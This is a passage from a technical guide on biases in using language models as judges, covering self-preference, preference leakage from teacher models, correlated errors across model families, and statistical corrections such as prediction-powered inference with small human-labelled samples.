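| Fixed questions from several writers, mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| The same, with more weight on writers whose tests agree with the mixture | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Across three kinds of task and two ways of generating questions, the full method lowered average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation from 0.655 to 0.833.

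Much of this improvement comes from dilution, because with three writers each model wrote only about a third of the questions it answers. The self-bias in an equal mixture of three was 0.031, about a third of the 0.100 for a single writer. With seven writers it was 0.008. But a candidate whose model wrote none of the questions doesn't get this advantage, so mixing is fairest when every candidate's model contributes or none does. Mixing also can't remove a mistake that all the writers make.

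### When the judge's relative trained the candidate

Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one. The stronger model is called the teacher and the new one the student. If the judge is the teacher or a relative of it, the judge may reward habits that the student learned from the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this problem its name. They distinguish three ways in which the teacher and the judge can be related:

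- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer built it by further training the other or trained it on the other's answers.
- They belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, so that the copies wouldn't already have been influenced by another model. The trained copies then answered questions from two public tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three models that had written the training answers compared the copies' answers in pairs.

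In one comparison on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's student faced Gemini's:

| Judge | Wins for GPT-4o's student | Wins for Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

Each judge picked its own student as the winner. GPT-4o gave its student 19.9% more wins than the two judges gave it on average (55.1/45.95), and Gemini gave its student 16.9% more (63.2/54.05). The *preference leakage score* is the average of these two figures, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the percentage-point gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 18.3.

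Averaged over the two tests, the score for this pair of teachers was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%, and for GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1% and 1.7%. The near-zero scores don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair judges, because the score measures only how far two judges disagree. It would also be near zero if each were as biased toward the other's students as toward its own.

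### Why checking family names isn't enough

A GPT judge and a Mistral candidate look unrelated, and under the definition of a family they are. But the Mistral candidate may have learned to write from GPT-4o. Li and colleagues tested how far the effect travels by changing the relation between teacher and judge, again with Mistral students:

| Relation | What they did | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
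| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each taught a student and judged | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | The students from the first row taught new Mistral students, and GPT-4o and Gemini judged those | 19.3% with the same prompts, 22.3% with new ones |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the first row's students | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged the first row's students | 2.8% |

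In the inheritance row, the teacher and student are both Mistral models, yet the preference is almost as strong as with direct teaching. In the last row, the models are related by name, but there is little preference. The older judges may have been less consistent, which would also lower the score. Either way, a model's family name is a poor guide to how strong the preference is.

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, with accuracy between 30% and 53% on a task where guessing would give about 50%. A small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left traces in the text. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing their formatting had nearly the same effect. This suggests that the judges were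 partly rewarding a familiar style, though the rewriting may also have changed the quality of the answers. The preference was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and stronger on writing and programming.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Training on the teacher's written answers produced the 23.6% score. The score was 5.2% when the student first learned from human-written examples and the teacher then only picked the better of two answers. Mixing the teacher's answers with other training data reduced the effect in proportion, but Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

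Evidence from public leaderboards is thin. Three Vicuna models trained on GPT output ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Many other differences between the two leaderboards could explain a gap that small.

Suppose the company's third assistant uses an open model that a contractor trained on answers from supplier A's model. The company should record that assistant as related to supplier A's model, whatever the open model is called. If the contractor won't say where the training data came from, the company can still compare several judges on the same replies, because that test doesn't require knowing the source. However, at least one judge must be unrelated to the undisclosed model that produced the training answers.

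Telling the judge to be impartial is unlikely to help. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on human-marked comparisons involving models trained on its output. Their measure of one-sided errors, which is zero for a fair judge, went from 17.8 to 18.3. Adjusting the judge's verdicts with a separate set of human-marked examples lowered it to 7.3.

### Systems built around the judge

A candidate can also benefit from the judge without any training. Suppose the company's assistant writes five drafts of each reply, uses the judge's model to mark them, and sends the first one that passes. The company then evaluates the assistant with the same judge.

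The judge whose marks the company compared with its staff's passed 80 of 100 replies. The staff marked 70 of the 100 right, including 65 that the judge passed. If each of the five drafts has the same chances as these replies, independently of the others, at least one will pass 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.2⁵), and a draft that passes will be right 81% of the time (65 of 80).

| Assistant | Score from the judge | Share actually right |
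|---|---|---|
| Sends its only draft | 80% | 70% |
| Sends the first of five drafts that the judge passes | nearly 100% | 81% |

The assistant has improved, but the score exaggerates how much and can't rise any further. A real assistant would improve less, because its five drafts would often contain the same mistake.

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz (2026) argues that search evaluation is heading this way. Developers use judges to reorder search results, filter training data and pick facts for reports. Dietz stresses that these uses bring real gains. When researchers used a published relevance judge to reorder the results of systems from a 2024 competition, several improved according to human assessors. The problem arises when a similar judge then scores the systems. Researchers usually establish that a judge is reliable by comparing its scores with people's on older systems, which had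 no judge inside them. That comparison is weak evidence that the judge is reliable on systems that have already selected whatever it scores highly.

Dietz's position paper adds no measurements, but *DoGMaTiQ* provides an example of the problem. The ten systems there that had used Llama scored too well on Llama's own test. Dietz thinks several judges or secret prompts would not be a lasting remedy, because developers can build those into their systems too. People are harder to copy, so Dietz wants fresh human judgements in every round of evaluation.

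Dietz also warns against standards that the judge could predict from the question alone. For "How do I claim travel expenses?", almost any model would predict that a good reply mentions a deadline, receipts and someone's approval. An assistant that was never given the company's documents could mention all three. If the standard contains only predictable items, a high score mostly shows that the judge and the assistant produce similar lists for expense claims.

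A requirement that a model can guess may be correct, but it does little to separate an informed reply from a plausible one. "45 days from the end of the trip" is more useful because a model has to find it in the documents. The company can test its criteria by giving the judge's model only the questions and asking what each answer should contain. If the model produces most of the criteria, they need more facts from the documents.

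### One family in three roles: DeepResearch Bench

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, evaluate research agents, systems that search the web at length and write long reports with citations. Human experts wrote the 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Google's models filled the other roles:

- The reference reports came from Google's Deep Research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in April 2025.
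- Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria for each task, set their weights and scored the reports.
- Google's agent was also a candidate. It came first with 48.88, ahead of OpenAI's agent with 46.98.

The judge scores the candidate's report and the reference report side by side. The final score is 100 × candidate/(candidate + reference), so 50 means that the two are equally good. The reference has less influence on the score than a golden answer to a factual question would, because a candidate can disagree with it and even beat it. The reference reports for Google's agent came from an earlier run of much the same system, so one would expect the agent to score close to 50.

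The design's circularity doesn't show that Google's agent scored too high. Du and colleagues compared the judge, Gemini, with experts on reports that four agents wrote for the 50 Chinese tasks. Gemini agreed with an expert's preference between two reports 71.3% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (68.4%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two OpenAI models did slightly worse as judges, at 68.1–70.9%. Removing the reference report lowered Gemini's agreement to 66.6%, so the reference seems to have helped.

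The agents' average scores from the judge and from people also had a correlation of 0.995. That makes a very large distortion unlikely, though the correlation covers only four agents. None of these figures directly measures whether Gemini scored Google's agent more generously than the experts did. Measuring that would require comparing the agent's lead under the judge with its lead under the experts, or repeating the scoring with other judges and references.

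In May 2026, the DeepResearch Bench project announced on its page that it was switching its judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because Google was about to retire the Gemini model. In a new comparison, GPT-5.5 agreed with human preferences 73.0% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 71.0%. The project put scores from the old and new judges on separate leaderboards, which keeps readers from mistaking a change of judge for progress.

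The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from Meituan, describes a September run that kept the original Gemini reports as references but used GPT-5.5 as the judge. Meituan's agent scored 55.25, so the judge now rates the best systems above the reference. The change separates the judge from the reference writer, but OpenAI's agent is now the candidate judged by a model from its own company.

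Other evaluations have copied the design with different models. *AgentDisCo* (2026) introduces a research agent and a new set of questions, with the agent's own reports as the references. Anyone who compares a rival with AgentDisCo on those questions is therefore using AgentDisCo's reports as the standard, although the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, comes from elsewhere.

*DeepResearch Bench II* (2026), from the same group as the original benchmark, drops the reference reports. It has 132 tasks and 9,430 yes-or-no criteria taken from articles by human experts. Models helped extract the criteria, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. This is much closer to what Dietz recommends, since a model can't easily guess an expert's specific findings from the question. Who should do the marking is still an open question. In Meituan's run, GPT-5.5 marked the reports from OpenAI's agent on this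 benchmark too.

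## Using several model families, and the errors they share

When one model family fills several roles, the usual remedy is to give each role to a different family. This limits favouritism and lets an evaluator test how much a score depends on one judge or one reference writer. It works less well against shared errors, because models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

### Separating the roles

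Suppose the company has one assistant, which runs on supplier A's model. It could organise the evaluation like this:

1. Supplier B's model writes the reference answers, with the source passages in its prompt.
2. Supplier C's model marks the assistant's replies against those references.
3. Supplier D's model marks the same replies against the same references.
4. Supplier E's model writes a second set of references for the same questions, and supplier C's model marks the replies again.

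Step 3 changes only the judge and step 4 changes only the references, so the company knows which change caused any shift in the score. Supplier E's model should search the documents itself instead of reusing the passages from step 1.

A company with access to only three suppliers should keep supplier A out of both writing the references and judging the answers. If it has to combine those two roles, supplier B's model can do both, although it will probably miss some of its own mistakes. The company should also ask what each model was trained on, since a judge can favour a model from another family that was trained on the judge's answers.

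### When every strong family is a candidate

Suppose the company is comparing assistants from suppliers A, B and C, and no other supplier has a model good enough to judge them. It can exclude each supplier's judge when marking that supplier's own assistant. But each assistant then has a different pair of judges, and some judges are stricter than others.

Suppose the three assistants are equally good and no judge is biased towards any of them. Judges A and B pass 80% of every assistant's replies, while judge C passes 70%. Assistants A and B each average 75%, because judge C marks them both. Assistant C averages 80%, because judge C is its own judge and is left out of its average.

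The company can avoid this by comparing two assistants at a time, using only judges unrelated to both. Judge B alone then scores assistants A and C, and gives each 80%. With five families, each pair would have three judges. The same rule works for references, so supplier B's model would also write the references for comparing A with C.

The company should then compare the rankings from different judges. If two assistants swap places when the judge changes, the company should treat them as tied until people have marked some of their replies.

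### Changing the judge at a scientific facility

*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. The assistant answers staff questions from logbooks, maintenance records and technical documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote its answers, and Anthropic's Claude models marked them against lists of required facts. Google's Gemini marked the full system's answers again. The two judges agreed on which facts were present with a kappa of about 0.8, and the share of essential facts found was nearly the same under both.

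The headline score is therefore unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of Claude. But both judges used the same gold answers, so any error in them would affect both judges' scores. GPT-5.4 also wrote the gold answers and the 50 questions, so the evaluation separated the judge from the candidate but not the reference writer.

This matters little for the paper's main comparison of five versions of the search system, because GPT-5.4 wrote the answers for all five. It matters more for a second comparison, in which ten models from four suppliers each wrote answers. GPT-5.4 came first, with 70.3% of the essential facts, and another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, was the best of the openly downloadable models, with 67.7%. They may have ranked so well because they were better, or because the gold answers suited OpenAI's models. A second set of gold answers, written by a model from another family, would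 help to show which. Sainju and colleagues plan to check the automatic marking against human judgement.

### Changing the writer in Sci2Pol

Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, did change the writer. Their benchmark has 18 tasks related to turning scientific papers into briefs for policymakers. OpenAI's o3 helped create the data for five of them, and GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, was one of the candidates.

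In one task, a model has to decide whether a paper supports or contradicts a claim. o3 wrote 850 claims with their correct labels, and experts reviewed them all and corrected three. Wu and colleagues then tested two candidates on claims written by DeepSeek-R1 instead:

| Writer of the claims | GPT-4o's score | DeepSeek-V3's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| Change | −11.7 | −10.0 |

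GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's scores both fell by 10 to 12 points, and DeepSeek-V3 stayed ahead. Wu and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1's claims are harder and that o3's claims gave GPT models no special advantage. The result makes a large advantage unlikely. GPT-4o did lose 1.7 points more than DeepSeek-V3, but a difference that small could be chance.

A small advantage would be hard to detect here, because both candidates scored nearly 100 on o3's claims and had almost no room to improve. Both scores could also have fallen because DeepSeek-R1 mislabelled more of its claims.

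In a second test, MiniMax-M2 replaced o3 as the writer of some reference texts for two writing tasks. No candidate's score moved by more than 0.9 points. But o3 had written only 20 of the 85 references in each task, so at least three-quarters of them stayed the same.

Changing the judge had a much larger effect. These are the scores with the original references:

| Task | Judge | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
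|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the policy problem | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Describe the policy problem | MiniMax-M2 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Describe the study's methods | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 72.8 | 64.1 |
| Describe the study's methods | MiniMax-M2 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 61.6 |

The three candidates rank in the same order in every row, but the scores are not comparable between judges. The gaps between candidates also depend on the judge. On the methods task, DeepSeek-V3 led Mistral Large by 26 points when Gemini was the judge and by 4 when MiniMax was.

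### What each change can rule out

| What the evaluator changes | What a stable ranking makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | One judge's taste or favouritism decided the ranking | Errors in the references, and mistakes that both judges make |
| Reference writer | One writer's style or individual errors decided the ranking | Mistakes that both writers make, and an outdated source |
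| Question writer | One writer's choice of questions suited a candidate | Questions that users ask but neither model would write |

If the ranking changes, the evaluator knows the result is fragile, but not which version is right. Every test in the table can also miss a mistake that two models share, because the models will agree with each other.

### How often unrelated models make the same mistake

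In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

They then used a regression to find which models were most alike. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither still had a rate of about 40%, three times the chance level. Choosing a judge from another family therefore removes only part of the problem.

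More accurate models also shared more errors. Based on the regression for Helm, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

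Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity, CAPA. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, except that the agreement expected by chance is calculated from the two models' accuracies.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions. Both would be wrong on 4%, and on a third of those they would pick the same wrong option. The expected agreement is therefore 64% + 1.3% = 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also detects when the models are uncertain in similar ways.

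Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models without a reference. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble strong judges and also deserve higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

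Goel and colleagues also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity was higher among the more accurate models. If that trend has continued, finding an independent judge has become harder as models have improved.

Wrong answer keys may explain some of this similarity. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and accurate models do this more often. But wrong keys would have to be very common to explain rates as high as 60%.

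### Judges that make each other's mistakes

These two studies mostly cover models from 2024 or earlier, but newer judges show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. One might expect Jev to make different mistakes from the other three.

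On a sample from the medical benchmark HealthBench, 92 of Jev's verdicts conflicted with the majority of the physicians. The three language models made the same errors in 55.8% of their verdicts on those cases. If their errors were independent of Jev's, the expected rate would be 27.5%, based on how often each judge made the same mistake elsewhere on the same criterion.

The other three judges repeated even the errors Jev was most confident about. On seven other sets of human-marked texts, they repeated 96.0% of these errors, against 50.3% expected. Many of them may not be clear errors, because the human raters had usually disagreed. But on HealthBench, the physicians were unanimous on 11 of Jev's 12 most confident errors, and the other judges repeated those 12 errors in 32 of 36 verdicts. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the confident errors on the seven sets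 almost as often as the cheaper ones.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

An evaluator might hope to overcome these errors by using a panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much a panel adds with a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If every judge's error has variance *σ*², the average of *n* independent errors has variance *σ*²/*n*. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance rises to *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would have this same variance.

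Five judges whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.5 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent votes. Ten count as about 1.8. The total stays below 1/*r*, which is 2, however many judges the evaluator adds.

Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge got 71.8%, and on two similar sets of questions it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or combining them in other established ways, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent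 judges.

People disagree about many of the sentences in these sets, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. Comparison with the best judge is also a demanding test for the panel, because an evaluator can identify the best judge only by having people mark a sample. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so a company with no human marks would still have done better with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

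*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used a panel of 21 judges, some from the same model family. It estimates that the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Rao and Callison-Burch, by contrast, found no jury that was clearly better than its most accurate member.

The correlations in *SynthAVE* show why the choice of judges matters more than their number. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so three judges from one family count as about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families count as about 1.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges counted as only 3.5 independent votes, and that judges still shared errors when they differed in family, prompt style or training seed.

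Treating every vote as separate evidence can also make a chance result look significant. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges each compared the same 100 pairs of answers. Counting all 1,000 votes gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Counting each pair once gave 1.52, well below it. An evaluator should therefore base margins of error on the number of questions.

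According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula gives the exact change in the noise of an average only when the judges' errors have equal variance. It also doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

### Using the majority answer as the reference

A vote can also produce golden answers. The company could ask models from three suppliers for the expense deadline and store whichever answer at least two of them give.

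Whether this helps depends on how hard the question is and how many errors the models share. Suppose each question has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, such as 45 days and 30 days. In the table, "half shared" means that the three models are all right or all wrong together on half the questions and make independent errors on the rest, so *r* is 0.5.

| Accuracy of each model | Errors | Majority answer is right | Unanimous answer is right |
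|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Independent | 90% | 98% |
| 80% | Half shared | 85% | 86% |
| 40% | Independent | 35% | 23% |
| 40% | Half shared | 38% | 36% |

On the easier questions, voting improves on a single model, but shared errors halve the gain and make unanimous agreement much weaker evidence that an answer is right. On the harder questions, most models choose the tempting wrong answer, so voting makes the reference worse, and unanimous answers are wrong more often than right.

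Real models show both problems. In Kohli's study, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that verdict was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer was often outvoted.

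*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. The exam's answer key may be wrong on some of these questions. Without a source, nobody can tell from the models' answers whether the mistake is theirs or the key's.

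A majority reference can also be circular. If assistants A and B both say 30 days and assistant C says 45, a vote among their models makes 30 days the golden answer, and C is marked wrong. The voting models should therefore come from families that aren't being tested.

Voting works best when the models' mistakes are occasional slips, such as misreading a clear passage. The company can make this more likely by having each model search the documents separately and cite the passage it used. Someone can then settle a disagreement by reading the cited passages instead of counting the answers. If two models cite the old handbook and one cites last spring's announcement, the golden answer is the 45 days given in the announcement.

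## Correcting the score with a small human-labelled sample, and reporting it

A vote among models can't reveal a mistake that all of them make, but a person who opens the finance announcement can see that 30 days is out of date. Having people mark every reply would defeat the purpose of using a judge, so they can mark a small sample of the replies that the judge has marked. The evaluator can then use the differences between their marks and the judge's to correct the judge's score.

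A few human marks can reduce scoring error more than many extra judges. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes estimating each judge's error rates from five human-marked datasets. This cut the largest error in the scores to 1.2%, half that of the best panel of 14 models.

Without human marks, an evaluator can't tell which of a judge's tendencies need correcting. For example, judges often favour longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that adjusting for length helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality. On a set of machine-written summaries, where people also gave longer ones higher scores, the adjustment made it harder to find the best summaries.

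The people marking the sample should work from the company's current documents and not see the judge's marks. If they mark against the reference answers instead, any errors in the references will remain in the corrected score.

### Solving for the true pass rate

A judge passes most of the right replies and some of the wrong ones. Let *p* be the true share of right replies and *m* the share that the judge passes. With FNR and FPR for the judge's false-negative and false-positive rates:

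*m* = *p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Solving for *p* gives the corrected score:

*p* = (*m* − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Suppose the company has two assistants, one of them related to the judge. The judge passes 80% of each assistant's replies and fails 5% of their correct ones. It passes 30% of the unrelated assistant's wrong replies, but 45% of the related assistant's.

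- Unrelated assistant: (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.30) = 0.50/0.65, or 77%.
- Related assistant: (0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.45) = 0.35/0.50, or 70%.

The judge's scores are identical, but the unrelated assistant is 7 points better. If the company used the 30% rate for both, it would miss the difference.

The judge's error rates have to come from a sample, so the corrected scores are uncertain. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 replies from each assistant, and people then mark another 200 from each.

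| | Unrelated assistant | Related assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right replies, according to people | 154 | 140 |
| Right replies that the judge fails | 8 (5%) | 7 (5%) |
| Wrong replies, according to people | 46 | 60 |
| Wrong replies that the judge passes | 14 (30%) | 27 (45%) |
| Corrected score, with 95% range | 77% (70% to 84%) | 70% (60% to 80%) |
| Score from the 200 human marks alone, with 95% range | 77% (71% to 83%) | 70% (64% to 76%) |

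If the company repeated the procedure with fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting 95% ranges would contain the true score. Here the human marks alone give narrower ranges than the correction, because the false-positive rates were estimated from only 46 and 60 wrong replies, and dividing by 0.65 or 0.50 magnifies every error in the estimates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when this correction beats using the human marks alone. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong replies has to mark more than about 85% of each correctly, even with unlimited judge marks. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they considered easier to judge.

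The correction is more useful when the human marks are old. Suppose the company improves the unrelated assistant, and the judge now passes 88% of its replies. The old human marks still give 77%, while the formula gives (0.88 − 0.30)/0.65, or 89%. The 89% is right only if the judge's error rates haven't changed. They might have, because the remaining mistakes may be the ones the judge is worst at spotting.

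### Error rates for each candidate

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that shared error rates can badly distort a comparison. In the test, Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
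| The judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted version | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared error rates made the judge's mistake much worse and gave a range that seemed to rule out a lead for Gemma. The formula's denominator, 1 − FNR − FPR, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. It was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. With separate rates for each model, the range no longer ruled out a lead for Gemma, but it was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, the second correction method, correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

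A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave a similar result. Its uncorrected marks put a model from its own family 11.5 points behind. Whether a judge and the model it marks share a family therefore does not reliably predict how error rates will differ.

Checking that two candidates' error rates look similar isn't enough to justify a shared correction either. On maths questions, Gemma and Qwen were only 0.3 points apart, and the denominators for Mistral Large, 0.40 and 0.52, were not clearly different. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a range that excluded zero. In the company's samples, the 95% ranges for the two false-positive rates overlap (about 19% to 45% and 33% to 57%), but using one rate for both assistants could still hide a real difference of 7 points.

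A judge's error rates can also differ between kinds of reply from the same assistant. It might be strict about dates and lenient about long explanations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of replies.

### Adding the average difference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't need separate error rates. It takes the judge's average mark on a large set of replies and adds the average difference between the human and judge marks on a small set:

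corrected score = judge's average + (human average − judge's average on the human-marked replies)

Suppose the judge marks 1,100 of an assistant's replies, and people also mark 100 of them, drawn at random. The judge passes 79% of those 100, while people pass 72%. The judge passes 80% of the other 1,000, so the corrected score is 80% + (72% − 79%) = 73%.

To calculate the range, the company also needs to know how many individual marks differ. Say the judge failed 4 of the 72 right replies and passed 11 of the 28 wrong ones, so it disagreed with people on 15. The variance of the differences is 0.15 − 0.07² = 0.145, and the margin of error is:

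1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.145/100) = 0.079, or 7.9 points

Nearly all of this margin comes from the second term. If the judge marked 100,000 replies instead of 1,000, the margin would fall only from 7.9 points to 7.5. People would have to mark more replies to narrow it much further.

When the judge is poor, plain PPI can be less precise than human marks alone. A weighted version, PPI++, avoids this by starting from the human average and using only part of what the judge adds:

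corrected score = human average + *w* × (judge's average − judge's average on the human-marked replies)

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and 0 ignores the judge. The weight that minimises the variance here is about 0.61.

| Method | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human marks alone | 72% | 8.8 points |
| Plain PPI | 73% | 7.9 points |
| Weighted PPI | 73% | 7.2 points |

With the weighted version, the 100 human marks are as informative as about 150 would be without a judge.

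PPI has a different weakness from the error-rate correction. It assumes the average gap between the judge's scores and people's scores is the same on the large and small sets, but that gap depends on how good the assistant is. In the earlier example, the judge overstated the original assistant's score by 3 points. Subtracting 3 points from the improved assistant's score of 88% gives 85%, but the judge's error rates, which haven't changed, imply a true score of 89%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason, while Fiedler found that weighted PPI with new human marks for each candidate was the most reliable method. Weighted PPI is the better choice for a company that can mark a new sample for every version of every assistant.

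### Drawing the sample at random

Both calculations assume that the marked replies are representative of the rest. If people mark only the doubtful replies, where they will find the most mistakes, the correction will be far too large.

Suppose a second judge disagrees with the first on 200 of the 1,000 replies. The first judge's pass rate is 20 points too high on those 200 and 4 points too high on the other 800. If people mark only replies from the 200, the company will subtract 20 points and report 60%. Weighting the two groups by size gives a correction of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 points and a score of about 73%.

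The company can still mark a larger share of the doubtful replies, as long as it draws at random within each group and weights the results. It should also keep every reply it draws, because if the markers skip questions that are hard to look up, the sample will leave out the replies on which the judge is probably least reliable.

### One human sample for nine systems: ARES

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of PPI to retrieval-augmented assistants. The software has a model write questions and answers from a set of documents, then uses them to train three small judges. One marks whether the retrieved passage is relevant, one whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and one whether the answer addresses the question. PPI then corrects the judges' scores using at least 150 human-marked examples.

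PPI worked even with a weak judge. On a set of conversations based on Wikipedia, the faithfulness judge was right only 62.5% of the time, but with 200 human labels the corrected score was 47.8%, against a true value of 45.8%. On news summaries, the judge was right 84% of the time, and the corrected score was 83.5%, against a true value of 85.9%. The correction worked less well with GPT-4's labels than with human ones.

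With 300 human marks, ARES ranked nine simulated assistants more accurately than 1,350 human marks did alone (150 per assistant). It needed 78% fewer marks because it used the same 300 for all nine assistants, but this kind of sharing made the comparison of Gemma and Qwen misleading. Sharing was safer in this test because Saad-Falcon and colleagues built the nine assistants by mixing right and wrong examples from the same sources in different proportions. Real assistants make different kinds of mistakes, so the company shouldn't expect the same saving.

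### Why a judge no better than the candidate saves few labels

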